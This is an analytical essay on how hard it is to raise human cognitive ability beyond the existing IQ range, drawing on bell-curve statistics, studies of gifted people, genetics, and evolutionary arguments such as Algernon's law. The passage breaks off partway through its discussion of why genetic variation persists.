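# How hard cognitive enhancement becomes beyond the existing human range

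## What it means to go beyond the human range, and what is lost without examples

Cognitive enhancement is the attempt to raise a person's mental abilities above the level they would otherwise have reached. Coffee and memory drills are minor examples. More ambitious proposals include brain implants, drugs that restore a childlike capacity to learn in adults, and selecting embryos or editing their genes. Most research concerns improvements within the existing human range, such as raising a poor memory to an average one. A smaller and more speculative literature covers enhancement beyond the top of that range, to levels of general ability that probably no one has ever had.

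People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this pattern general cognitive ability, or *g*. IQ tests estimate *g*. Test makers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of distance from the average, at 15 points, so an IQ of 145 lies at +3 SD.

### How rare each level is

The usual model treats ability as normally distributed, which means that it follows the bell curve. For large *z*, the share of people more than *z* SDs above the average is then roughly

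$$P(Z>z) \approx \frac{1}{z\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-z^2/2}$$

Because the exponent in the normal distribution depends on the square of *z*, each additional standard deviation makes people rarer by a larger factor than the one before. People above +4 SD are about 43 times rarer than people above +3 SD, and people above +7 SD are nearly 800 times rarer than people above +6 SD.

| Level | IQ | Rarity | Expected number alive | Expected number ever born |
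|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 SD | 145 | 1 in 740 | 11 million | 158 million |
| +4 SD | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 260,000 | 3.7 million |
| +5 SD | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,400 | 34,000 |
| +6 SD | 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 116 |
| +7 SD | 205 | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The rarities up to +6 SD match a table from a defunct website that Thompson preserves in *Visualising brightness*, and the last row follows from the same curve. The U.S. Census Bureau projected a world population of 8.2 billion in July 2026 (*World Population Day*, 2026). The Population Reference Bureau (PRB) roughly estimates that 117 billion people have ever been born (*How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*). On these numbers, about eight living people are above +6 SD, and there is about an 86 percent chance that nobody at +7 SD has ever been born. The most able person in history would have an IQ near 201 on this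 curve. Many of the 116 people ever born above +6 SD will have died as children, since PRB puts life expectancy at birth at around ten years for most of the human past.

All of this assumes that the bell curve holds even at +6 SD, where nobody has counted people to check. As the psychologist Russell Warne explains in *The IQ Bell Curve Explained*, test makers deliberately scale their scores to follow the curve. An IQ of 190 (+6 SD) is therefore a rank, roughly "among the eight best alive", and an IQ of 205 (+7 SD) is a rank in a population about a hundred times larger than the real one. Treating +7 SD as an *amount* of ability means assuming that something in the brain is itself normally distributed. There is some reason to assume this, because a trait that is the sum of thousands of small independent influences tends towards a bell curve, but the curve is a poor approximation at the extremes,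 even when it fits the middle well.

A small departure from the normal distribution would change the table's figures substantially. Suppose that one person in a hundred belongs to a group with the same average as everyone else but a spread 20 percent wider. No ordinary sample of test scores would reveal it. Yet the number of living people above +6 SD would rise from eight to about thirty, and the expected number of people ever born above +7 SD would rise from 0.15 to about three. If the distribution instead had thinner tails, the real range might end below +6 SD. Near +6 SD is a reasonable estimate of where the existing human range ends, but not a precise one.

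### Four things that "harder" can mean

The claim that enhancement gets harder beyond the existing human range may mean that a working intervention is harder to find. There are known faults to repair at the bottom of the range, such as lead poisoning, but nobody has such a list for the top. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who according to Mother Jones (2026) founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024 to build a case for editing the genes of human embryos, writes in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) that removing lead should be a priority but would do little for humanity's maximum intelligence.

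The claim may instead be that each further gain is harder to achieve than the last. If a couple could choose the best of 10 embryos on some genetic score, that embryo would average 1.5 SDs above the batch mean, where the SD measures the spread within the batch. The best of 100 would average 2.5 SDs above the mean, and the best of 1,000 would average 3.2. Each tenfold increase in embryos adds less than the one before. Gains shrink in this way from the first embryo onward, with no special change at +6 SD.

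Or the *side effects of each unit* may grow. A change that is harmless in small amounts can be harmful in large ones. Algernon's law claims that any simple change that raises intelligence reduces reproductive fitness or was unavailable to evolution, which is one reason to look for hidden drawbacks.

Finally, it may become harder to know whether the intervention worked, because the comparison groups for existing tests don't extend close to +6 SD.

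One of these difficulties can arise without the others. A method might be cheap, harmless and effective, yet its inventors might have no way to show that it works. The lack of examples directly makes it harder to find interventions, foresee side effects and measure results. It affects cost per unit only indirectly, by making interventions less well targeted.

### What a living example supplies

An exemplar is a real person who has the level of ability aimed at, and whom researchers can study or copy. Most obviously, an exemplar proves that the level is possible. Whatever John von Neumann's exact score would have been, he showed that a human brain running on about twenty watts could do the mathematics he did, but nobody has shown that such a brain can reach +7 SD.

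A highly able person can also serve as a template, because copying what made them able doesn't require understanding why it did. Identical twins are a natural example of the same genome being used twice.

The remaining uses of exemplars are statistical and require many people. One is to provide data for predictors, the formulas that estimate a trait from a genome. According to Gwern Branwen's review *Embryo selection*, the price of reading a whole genome had fallen from millions of dollars to about $500 by 2016, which allowed researchers to assemble datasets of millions of people. But a random sample of one million contains only about 32 people above +4 SD, and most likely none above +5 SD. Exemplars are also needed to calibrate tests, because establishing that a puzzle separates +6 SD from +5 SD requires giving it to people at both levels. Their health records are a third use, but eight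 people would provide little evidence even if anybody knew who they were. If doctors examined all eight and found no case of some disorder, the true rate at that level could still be as high as 31 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

The five uses of examples therefore fail at different levels. A proof or a template needs only one person, so both remain available to the end of the range. A useful health record needs thousands of people, so it is already failing around +5 SD, and the random samples used to train a predictor include almost nobody above +4 SD. Examples gradually become scarcer until they run out near +6 SD.

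### Five terms from genetics

How much this matters depends a good deal on how genes affect the brain, and the argument needs five terms.

*Heritability* is the share of the variation in a trait, in a given population, that is associated with genetic differences. If mixed seed is grown in even soil, nearly all the variation in the plants' height will be heritable. Heritability will be lower if the same seed is grown in patchy soil, even though the genes are the same. Benson-Tilsen writes that genetic variation explains more than 7 of every 10 IQ points. More precisely, a heritability of 0.7 means that genetic differences account for 70 percent of the *variance* (the square of the SD) between people, not 70 percent of one person's score.

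A *polygenic score* adds up many genetic variants, each weighted by its estimated effect. If one variant has a weight of +0.3 points per copy and another has −0.1, a person with two copies of the first and one of the second scores +0.5. Real scores include thousands of variants or more and capture only part of the heritable variation.

A variant has an *additive effect* if its effect is the same whatever other variants the person carries. For example, a variant that adds two millimetres to a short person's height also adds two millimetres to a tall person's. In *epistasis*, variants interact, so the effect of one depends on which others are present. Labrador retrievers have one gene that makes the coat black or brown and another that controls whether dark pigment reaches the coat. In a yellow Labrador, swapping the black variant for the brown one leaves the coat yellow.

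*Pleiotropy* occurs when one variant affects several traits. For example, variants that disable the enzyme that breaks down the amino acid phenylalanine cause intellectual disability if the condition is untreated, and they also lighten the hair and skin. Anyone who selects a variant for one of its effects also gets the others.

### Copying and designing

Benson-Tilsen sorts the proposed methods by where their knowledge comes from. Gene editing, embryo selection, and drugs that imitate the brain's own developmental signals "copy nature's work". Billions of people amount to billions of natural experiments, and researchers can observe which genomes go with more ability and make more like them. Other methods require us to "figure it out ourselves", by working out what a brain needs to think better and then building it. These include brain emulation (running a simulated brain on a computer and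 then improving the software), mental techniques, and tools that take over parts of thinking.

He is an advocate who thinks germline engineering, the alteration of genes that children inherit, is the method that will work. He sets its goal at +7 SD and no further because of the risks. He says the numbers in his summary table are made up. The division is still useful because the two groups of methods stand to lose different things when there are no more examples to learn from.

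Copying loses the most without examples, because it relies entirely on observing people. Benson-Tilsen concedes that genome studies do not yield the knowledge needed to build a brain, only scores that rank genomes. Because these scores do not explain *why* one genome does better than another, they cannot be used to predict where the pattern will stop. In his own example, he takes a published score that explains a little over 12 percent of the variance in IQ. The square root of that gives a correlation between score and IQ of about 0.35, which he rounds down to a third. Raising the score by 10 SDs should therefore raise IQ by 3.3 SDs, or 50 points. Some 3.5 million living people have an IQ of 150 or more, but a score of +10 SD would occur by chance only about once in 10²³ births. The child would have a familiar level of ability but a genome with no counterpart anywhere, so this method runs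 out of genomes to learn from long before it reaches a level of ability that no living person has.

Copying variants can still work beyond the human range because living, mostly healthy people carry every variant on the list, and only the combination is new. If the effects are additive, their sum predicts ability past +6 SD as it did below. If variants that rarely occur together interact strongly (epistasis), the prediction fails by an amount that nobody can estimate from the people now alive. Pleiotropy raises the same worry about health, because a side effect too small to notice from one variant may add up over a thousand. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) expect editing at many sites in human embryos to become feasible within three decades, and they calculate that it could in theory cut susceptibility to disease by extreme amounts. Their goal has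 many living examples, because most people never develop any given disease, whereas ability above the human range would be a new outcome as well as requiring a new genome.

How much human variation can teach us about going beyond the human range also depends on what causes it. A commenter on Econlib, an economics website, argued that ability varies with brain size and with the number of neurons given to a task, so multiplying neurons tenfold would lead far past anything observed. On this view, people differ in quantities that can be increased further. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, is less hopeful. It describes how each generation brings new harmful mutations that selection removes only slowly, so people vary in ability however hard the basic design is to improve. Breaking a random piece of a machine usually makes it worse, but doesn't reveal which piece to add. If most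 differences between people are damage of this sort, copying from existing people can assemble an unusually undamaged brain, perhaps a better one than has ever existed, but can't improve it further. If most are differences in quantities such as neuron number, enhancement can go further, though the commenter's tenfold increase is a guess about a brain that nobody has seen work.

Designing loses less than copying at the edge of the human range, because a designer of thinking tools has no template even at +1 SD. According to Benson-Tilsen, the basic problem is that human thinking is neither visible nor understood, so people cannot share, reproduce or debug their solutions. For a designer, then, +6 SD is not much of a boundary when finding an intervention, but it still is when testing one. In discussing emulation, he asks what reference engineers could use to check the parts of a simulated brain.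 A normal brain is a partial reference, but engineers building a brain meant to surpass every living one would have no reference for the part that matters. Electrical connections between two brains fare no better, although he counts them as copying because neurons already organise themselves once connected. No one has ever grown up with electrodes joining their brain to another person's, so the makers of such a link would be copying the neurons but designing the rest, with no health records from earlier users at any level of ability.

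## Studies of the most able people, and what tests can measure

If high ability became useless or harmful beyond some level, the first signs should appear among the most able people alive. Much of the evidence about them comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. The plan was to follow participants for fifty years, and Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) reported that there were more than 6,000 of them.

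Most of the people studied entered through talent searches, which invited children of about 12 with high marks on school tests to sit the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Because the SAT is meant for 17-year-olds, it separates bright children who would all get nearly everything right on a test for their own age. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, 2010) puts the start of the top 1 percent at 390 points out of 800 in mathematics, which leaves 410 points to distinguish among the children above that score.

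In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) sorted more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 percent, into four groups by SAT score. More than 25 years later, people in the top group were more likely than those in the bottom group to have doctorates, patents, publications and high incomes. In one such comparison, 13.2 percent of the top quarter held a patent, against 4.8 percent of the bottom quarter. The gap appeared early. In a ten-year follow-up described by Wai (2005), the top quarter did better on over 90 percent of 37 educational measures.

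The same pattern continues among higher scorers. Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2006), in *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, surveyed 380 people who before age 13 had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on mathematical or verbal reasoning. By their early thirties, 52 percent of the men and 54 percent of the women had doctorates. The figures for two of the study's top-1-percent cohorts were 28 and 24 percent.

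Some outcomes show a less clear advantage. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* reports that 4.1 percent of two top-1-percent cohorts had tenure at a major research university four decades after selection. Lubinski and Benbow give 7.5 percent for 320 people in the top 1 in 10,000, but only 4.3 percent for 259 similar people from a Duke University programme. Both groups had had about ten fewer years to earn tenure than the top-1-percent cohorts. Careers are also an imprecise measure of ability, because people choose them. In the 2006 survey, 27 percent of 586 former graduate students from leading science and engineering programmes held patents, compared with 15 percent of the 380.

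The 380 people were about as satisfied with their lives as people in general. They had few children, an average of 0.61 for the men and 0.44 for the women. Women with graduate degrees had similarly few at that age, so the years spent in education may explain it.

Lubinski and Benbow estimate that nearly everyone selected at this level has an IQ above 160 (+4 SD). But a random sample of 380 people from above +4 SD would typically include only three or four above +5 SD, and would have only about a 1 percent chance of including anyone above +6 SD.

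### Whether more ability stops helping

In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) tested the popular idea that more ability stops helping, or starts to hurt, beyond an IQ of about 100 or 120. They used four long-term studies, the earliest from 1957, with 48,558 participants from the general population in the United States and Britain. They compared straight-line and curved relationships between ability in youth and later outcomes. If too much ability were harmful, the curve would rise and then fall.

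Most outcomes either improved steadily with ability or were almost unrelated to it. Ability accounted for between 0.2 and 26 percent of the variation, depending on the kind of outcome, and nearly all the bends in the curves were too slight to matter in practice. This is strong evidence against a reversal at 120 but weak evidence about +4 SD. A representative sample of that size would include about 66 people above +3 SD and only one or two above +4 SD, too few to move the curve much even if their lives went very badly.

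### Illness among highly able people

The best-known evidence that high intelligence has drawbacks comes from Karpinski and colleagues (2018), who surveyed 3,715 members of American Mensa, a society for people who have scored in the top 2 percent on an IQ test. The members reported higher rates of mood disorders, neurodevelopmental disorders and immune diseases than the national averages. Some readers took this as support for "hyperbrain theory", the idea that very able people have nervous systems that cannot properly relax.

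Samples of Mensa members can mislead because of how people come to join. Williams, Peyre and colleagues (2022) point out in *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders* that children often take an IQ test because a parent or teacher has noticed a problem. Suppose that 10 percent of highly able children have a given disorder, the same as other children, and that those who have it are three times as likely to be tested as those who don't. Then 25 percent of the highly able children who have been tested will have the disorder, even though high ability does not raise the risk. Only some of the people who qualify for Mensa then join, which may distort the sample further.

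Williams and colleagues avoided both filters by using the UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers aged 40 to 69 when they joined. They compared 16,137 people more than 2 SDs above the average with 236,273 people within 2 SDs of it, on 32 disorders and traits. The able group had 31 percent lower odds of general anxiety and 33 percent lower odds of post-traumatic stress disorder, and did not have a significantly higher rate of any mental disorder. There were too few cases of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and several other conditions for a reliable comparison. Biobank volunteers are healthier than the British population, which biases the sample, although the bias affects both groups.

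Two physical differences did appear. The able group had 13 percent higher odds of having an allergy. This was mainly due to eczema and to food and other allergies, as hay fever and asthma were no more common. Their odds of being short-sighted were 93 percent higher, or 75 percent higher after adjusting for education. Williams and colleagues think that intelligence and short sight share genetic causes, which would make this a real case of pleiotropy. If the odds kept rising at the same rate, they would be about seven times the average at +7 SD. Glasses can correct most short sight, but the calculation shows how a side effect that is minor at +2 SD could become common beyond the existing human range.

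A newer study, *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders* (Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues, 2025), avoids the problem of volunteers by using Norway's compulsory conscription tests, which 96 percent of eligible men attended. It matched the scores of 272,351 men, tested at about 18, with their doctors' diagnoses at ages 36 to 40. The share of men diagnosed with a mental disorder fell with each step up in ability, from 30 percent in the lowest of nine groups to 10 percent in the highest.

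Family background might explain such a result. Participants in earlier research on gifted children were healthier than average, but they also came from homes about 1 SD above average in socioeconomic status, according to *A Century of Findings on Intellectual Precocity* (2023). Nordmo and colleagues therefore compared brothers. The abler brother still had a lower risk, although the difference shrank by over a third. The researchers also could not rule out that able men visit their doctors less.

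Bipolar disorder may be the exception. In Norway it had little relation to ability. A systematic review, *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, describes two long-term studies in which more able people had a higher risk of it, but one of them counted anyone with an IQ above 115 as highly able.

Together, the Biobank and Norwegian results suggest that the Mensa excess came from sampling, but this inference applies only to people around +2 SD. The top Norwegian group begins at the 96th percentile and has about 11,000 members, of whom perhaps nine are above +4 SD. Even if all nine were ill, the group's rate would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

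### People who are extreme in one ability

Savants have an outstanding skill, such as naming the weekday of any date, alongside a disability, often autism. They show that extreme ability in one area can occur together with a general impairment, but not that one causes the other. The definition of a savant includes the disability, so it excludes people who have the same skill without one. Extreme ability may still reduce other abilities, but savants are not enough to establish this.

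Prodigies, children who perform at an adult professional level, are evidence for the opposite. *Child Prodigy* (Ruthsatz and Urbach, 2012) traces their talent to high general intelligence, exceptional working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and attention to detail. People with exceptional autobiographical memory can recall what they did on almost any day going back decades. They do about as well as other people on most ordinary memory tests, so their ability doesn't seem to weaken other kinds of memory, though some find the constant recall a burden.

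Regression to the mean can also look like a trade-off between abilities. If two abilities correlate at 0.5, people at +5 SD in one will average +2.5 SD in the other. Their second ability will look weak beside the first even though it is far above average. A real trade-off would put their average in the second below +2.5 SD, and establishing that would require data on many people at +5 SD.

### Why tests fail at the top

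Extending this evidence to higher levels of ability requires identifying people at those levels. An IQ is a rank within a norm sample, a group that the test maker picks to represent the population. A sample of 2,000 contains about three people above +3 SD and has a 94 percent chance of containing nobody above +4 SD. Test makers extrapolate higher scores from the normal curve.

Tests also have too few hard questions to distinguish among the most able people. One part of the Norwegian test has 36 visual puzzles, and two men who solve all 36 get the same score however much their abilities differ. Near this ceiling, one careless slip can lower a score as much as a real difference in ability would. Chance also inflates the highest scores, because people who reach the top tend to have been lucky on the day. The Norwegian test has a reliability of 0.77, meaning that 77 percent of the variation in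 scores reflects real differences and the rest is noise. Men in its top group score about +2.2 SD on average, so their real average is probably nearer +1.7 SD.

Test ceilings partly explain the old belief that ability stops mattering above some threshold. Lubinski and Benbow argue that checking this belief fairly requires an exam hard enough to separate people within the top 1 percent, large samples, rare achievements as outcomes, and decades of follow-up. Some of their participants reached the top of the SAT before age 13, and nearly all would have reached it by 17 or 18, so their scores would have looked alike.

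Giving children a test meant for older people raises the highest level of ability that can be measured, but this works only because some older people do better on the test. No such group exists for an adult above the existing human range.

### Whether there is still one thing to measure

A score at +7 SD is also meaningful only if mental tests still measure a common ability at that level. Charles Spearman, the psychologist who proposed *g*, reported in the 1920s that tests correlated less strongly among ordinary children than among children with intellectual disabilities. Psychologists call the general pattern of weaker correlations in abler groups Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Similarly, people in the general public who sprint well also tend to run marathons well, because they are fit, but a body built for world-class sprinting is poorly suited to marathons.

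Spearman's law may well hold at the top, but the uneven scores of the most able children are poor evidence for it. Lubinski and Benbow show that some children in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematics had verbal scores only around the cutoff for the top 1 percent, which is +2.3 SD. Such scores would occur even if the correlation between the two abilities did not weaken at the top. If it were 0.7 throughout the population, children at +3.7 SD in mathematics would average +2.6 SD in verbal ability, and many would score lower. Selecting people for an extreme score on one test is enough to produce uneven profiles, and test ceilings weaken the measured correlations further.

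If correlations do fall, the meaning of a given level becomes unclear. Suppose someone scores +4 SD on each of three tests. If the tests correlate at 0.7, the combined score is about +4.5 SD, a level that one person in 260,000 reaches. If they correlate at 0.4, the same three scores combine to +5.2 SD, which one person in 8 million reaches.

### Measures with natural units

In an online discussion of enhancement, one commenter compared IQ with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. Diamond is 10 and corundum is 9, but diamond is several times harder. A new mineral that scratched diamond would rank above it, but its rank would not show how much harder it was.

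Gwern Branwen's answer is that some mental tests have real units. Reaction time is measured in milliseconds, vocabulary in words, and digit span in the number of digits a person can repeat after one hearing. If researchers know how strongly such a measure correlates with *g*, they can predict how someone at +7 SD in *g* should score. Suppose people can repeat an average of 5 digits backwards, with an SD of 1.5, and that their scores correlate with *g* at 0.5. Someone at +7 SD should then average +3.5 SD on the task, or about ten digits.

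No single measure would identify a mind beyond the existing human range. On these assumptions, about one living person in 4,300 can already repeat ten digits backwards, and such people average only +1.75 SD in *g*. Researchers would need many measures, and would have to assume that the correlations hold where nobody has checked them. Practice is also a problem because people can train themselves to repeat dozens of digits without getting better at other tasks.

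Test makers could also make the problems harder, by cutting the time allowed, counting wrong attempts, or combining more rules in each visual puzzle. Chess offers a model for putting the results on one scale. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score on average

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64 percent. Chess programs that no human can beat still get ratings, through a chain of opponents of intermediate strength. A mental test could rate people against problems in the same way, but every link in the chain adds error, and a chain from +4 SD to +7 SD would need links that don't yet exist. It is easier to show that someone outperforms everybody alive than to say by how much.

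Some measures count what people produce instead of ranking them. AI Impacts cites a 1957 finding by the physicist William Shockley that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of entrants scored 0 and someone scored 100. AI Impacts concludes that the human range is wide compared with the range of ability below it, but does not estimate how much lies above it. Training and effort cause some of these differences, but the best performers do not seem to cluster at a similar level, which they might if human brains were close to a limit on performance.

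### How far the absence of a cliff extends

None of these studies found a level at which higher ability suddenly becomes harmful. Such a threshold is unlikely to lie exactly where the samples end, so it is reasonable to expect that people slightly above the best-studied levels would be well. The evidence for expecting the same at +7 SD is much weaker, because a harm that grows gradually with ability could be too small to detect in every sample so far and still be serious at that level.

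Suppose that a serious disorder affects half of all people at +7 SD and becomes ten times rarer with each SD below that. It would affect 5 percent of people at +6 SD, 0.5 percent at +5 SD and 0.05 percent at +4 SD. We would expect less than one case among the 380 people in the 2006 survey. About a dozen or a few more of the 2,400 living people above +5 SD might have the disorder. They would be scattered around the world and mostly untested, and their doctors would have no reason to connect the disorder with ability.

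## Why evolution and physics have not already made brains better

The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but fossil skulls show no clear increase in brain size over the last hundred thousand years. If greater cognitive ability helped people survive and raise children, it is unclear why the average person isn't already at today's +3 SD. Whatever held ability back in the past may also limit deliberate attempts to raise it.

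### Algernon's law

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Algernon's Law* (1996) that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." He took the name from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery makes a mouse brilliant for a while before its mind collapses.

His argument starts from the brain's recent expansion. Because much of the brain's machinery is new, its parts have had little time to become so interdependent that none can change alone. A single mutation that greatly raised intelligence should therefore have been able to spread. None has, so he concludes that any such mutation must have side effects that outweigh its benefits.

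The strength of this argument depends on how many chances evolution had. A specific change to one letter of the genome appears in roughly 1 in 250 million genome copies per generation. For much of prehistory, humans were genetically equivalent to a breeding population of about 10,000 people, or 20,000 genome copies, so that change would have appeared about once every 12,500 generations. Even most useful mutations die out by chance. The probability that one becomes established is about twice the proportional advantage it gives in surviving children.

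A mutation with a 10 percent advantage would take hold one time in five, after an expected wait of about 1.6 million years. With a 1 percent advantage, the wait would be 16 million years, far longer than humans have existed. If a hundred different mutations would have the same effect, both waits would be a hundred times shorter. The law is thus persuasive for large benefits that many mutations could produce, but much less persuasive for small or unusual ones.

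Yudkowsky listed exceptions to the law. Some evolutionary disadvantages are tolerable or treatable, and what is good for a person's genes may not be good for the person. Engineers can also combine changes that are harmful separately but helpful together, which evolution would need aeons to assemble. He compared the law to Murphy's law, which engineers need to know even though it isn't absolute. In a 2002 mailing-list post, *Re: improvement via evolution*, he softened the wording to "probably" a disadvantage and argued that complex systems are not necessarily harder to improve, since evolution has given them more points at which a small mutation can make a coordinated change.

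Others have since applied the law more broadly. *What is Algernon's Law?* points out that some people apply it to every kind of biological enhancement and others only to intelligence, and that some treat it as strict and others as a rough guide. In *The Algernon Argument* (2010), Gwern Branwen used it to judge drugs and supplements and listed loopholes. An online post, *the evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement*, offers iodine and coffee as counterexamples. Iodine is a poor counterexample because supplements correct a deficiency and restore ability that people would otherwise have had.

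None of these versions of the law depends on where the human range ends. The law compares an altered brain with an ordinary one, so it applies to a pill that adds 15 points to an average IQ as much as to a treatment that takes someone to +7 SD. It also covers only *simple* changes, which excludes editing a thousand variants in one embryo.

### The evolutionary optimality challenge

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg turned the suspicion behind Algernon's law into a procedure. For any proposed enhancement, they ask why humans have not already evolved that way, a question they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. They compare evolution to a great engineer whose work an amateur hopes to improve, then look for the ways the comparison is wrong, since that is where an amateur might succeed. They find three kinds of answer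 to the challenge, and mathematical ability can illustrate all of them.

One answer is that *trade-offs have changed*. Hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to about five or ten, but they also had to watch for predators at the edge of their vision. The brain handles numbers with circuits closely linked to spatial attention, so an enhancement might improve arithmetic but reduce peripheral awareness. That would have been a bad trade on the savannah but might be worthwhile in an office. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the chapter, suggests that stronger abstract reasoning could be worth having even if it left less of the cortex for smell or for navigating by landmarks.

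The resources available to people have changed, as well as the demands on them. Food is now plentiful in rich countries, so a brain that uses more energy no longer puts a person at risk of starvation. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest, for example, that more brain growth in the womb or a slightly longer period of growth in infancy would have been dangerous in the past but might be beneficial now.

Another answer is that *people value things that evolution did not favour*. Suppose that greater mathematical ability led people to have fewer children. Evolution would have selected against it, but many people would accept the trade-off. Bostrom and Sandberg note that IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies, and the top scorers in the 2006 survey averaged less than one child each by their early thirties. For this answer to apply, someone must identify how an enhancement would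 reduce reproduction and judge that acceptable. An unidentified drawback could turn out to be a disease.

The remaining answer is that *evolution could not have produced the trait*, or has not had time to. Evolution could not have put silicon chips in the brain to do arithmetic. It can also get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change is harmful although a large set of changes would help. It is also slow. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a variant with a 0.1 percent advantage needs 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01 percent of the population to half of it, while one with a 10 percent advantage needs 92 generations. (They call the variant recessive, but these figures fit one that helps in a single copy. A truly recessive variant with a 0.1 percent advantage would need about ten million generations.) Writing is about 5,500 years old, or 220 generations, so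 even a variant that gave a 1 percent advantage by helping with written mathematics would still be rare.

The procedure is not always conclusive. When nobody can explain why a trait has not evolved, Bostrom and Sandberg advise great caution unless long use or animal experiments provide other evidence of safety. A convincing explanation that doesn't involve harm removes one special reason for pessimism, but the ordinary risks of any new treatment remain.

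The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected in 2011 that this reasoning overrates how well evolution optimises. Bostrom and colleagues reply that overrating evolution can only produce false alarms, so a proposal that passes anyway deserves more confidence. Their reply is correct but incomplete, since plausible evolutionary explanations are easy to invent and a proposal can also pass because of a wrong one.

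The possible reasons why evolution has not already raised general ability differ inside and outside the existing human range. People at +3 SD exist, so evolution can evidently produce such brains, and inability cannot explain why the average person doesn't have one. The explanation must be a trade-off, a lack of time or a lack of reproductive benefit. At +7 SD, inability is also a possible explanation, because no living person shows that such a brain can evolve. But the absence of anyone at +7 SD is not evidence that evolution is unable to produce such brains, because on the normal curve there would probably have been no such person even if it could.

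### Whether gains in one mental function cost another

Some psychologists argue that trade-offs explain why natural populations lack certain small molecular changes that improve memory in the laboratory. In their view, each mental function has settled at a compromise level, and increasing it would impair performance on the same task or a different one.

Attention shows how a task can suffer from too much of a useful quality. Suppose that *t* seconds spent on one goal yield a total benefit *F(t)*, with each second yielding less than the one before, and that switching to a new goal takes *T* seconds. The benefit per second is *F(t)/(t+T)*, and it is highest at the time *t\** that satisfies

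$$F'(t^*)=\frac{F(t^*)}{t^*+T}$$

A person should switch goals when the current goal's yield per second has fallen to the average. If *F(t)* = 1 − e^(−0.6*t*) and switching takes five seconds, it is best to stay for 2.9 seconds. Someone who stays for ten seconds gets 36 percent less per second. A drug that prolongs attention should therefore help distractible people and hinder those who already stay for about the best time. Some stimulant trials have found roughly this pattern.

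The evidence that improving one mental function harms others is a collection of cases. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit but who struggled to recognise faces because every change of expression looked new to him. People with a large working memory often fail to notice their own name in speech they are ignoring, and they recall fewer items from a list after a change of context. Psychologists also cite savants, but savants have a disability by definition.

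These cases concern single functions, not *g*. Scores on different mental tests correlate positively, which they would not do if improving one ability generally weakened another. Working memory is the closest of these cases to *g*, because the two correlate strongly, but its drawback, failing to hear one's name while concentrating, is minor. The positive correlations don't rule out drawbacks that mental tests don't measure, such as hunger, infertility or disease.

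One case does concern general ability, and it is the most disputed. In 2006 Cochran, Hardy and Harpending proposed that certain inherited disorders, including Tay-Sachs and Gaucher disease, are common among Ashkenazi Jews because carrying a single copy of the variant raises intelligence. Bostrom and Sandberg describe the evidence as circumstantial. The main evidence they cite is that patients with Gaucher disease are overrepresented in occupations associated with high IQ. Gwern Branwen overstated the evidence when he called these disorders a perfect demonstration of Algernon's law in an online exchange. The direct test would compare carriers with their relatives who are not carriers. Chance can also make a harmful variant common in a population that descends from few founders, even if the variant doesn't benefit carriers. Even if the proposal were true, genetic screening could ensure that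 a child had only one copy, and the serious diseases affect people with two.

In its general form, the argument implies that if evolution had settled on today's average as the best compromise, everyone above average would already be at a disadvantage. Losses near an optimum usually grow with the square of the distance from it, so a 1 percent loss in surviving children at +3 SD, which no study would detect, would become 5.4 percent at +7 SD. The square rule may fail that far out, but nothing in the argument implies a sudden jump at +6 SD. The loss is also in reproduction under ancestral conditions, so the enhanced person might not experience it as a harm.

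### Why people still differ genetically

Inherited differences account for much of the variation in ability between people. If every variant that raises ability had also helped people leave more descendants, selection should by now have spread those variants to everyone, and most of these differences would have disappeared. The reason they persist affects how far copying existing variants can raise ability.

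On the *mutation-selection* account, the differences are mostly damage. Every child is born with around 60 to 70 new mutations. Most do nothing, but a few are slightly harmful. A harmful variant settles at the frequency where mutation creates new copies as fast as selection removes old ones, which is roughly

$$q \approx \frac{\mu}{c}$$

where *μ* is the mutation rate at that site and *c* is the share of surviving offspring that one copy costs. With *μ* at 1 in 100 million and *c* at 0.1 percent, the variant would make up 1 in 100,000 copies of the gene. Many thousands of sites could each contribute a rare fault of this kind, and the faults would differ from one family to the next.

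On the *trade-off* account, variants persist because none is best for everyone. In the standard example, sickle-cell anaemia, one copy of the variant protects against malaria but two copies cause the disease, so selection keeps the variant at a moderate frequency. When both parents have one copy, on average a quarter of their children will have two. A variant may also help only while it is rare, which some researchers have suggested as an explanation for sociopathy. Or conditions may change too often for any variant to remain the best for long. Bostrom and Sandberg add that a population spread around a peak of fitness may survive such changes better than one concentrated on it.

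The two accounts differ on which variants should be rare. If most differences are damage, as the mutation-selection account holds, the version of a variant that lowers ability should usually be the rarer one. A frequent objection is that, among common variants, the rarer version seems to raise ability about as often as it lowers it.

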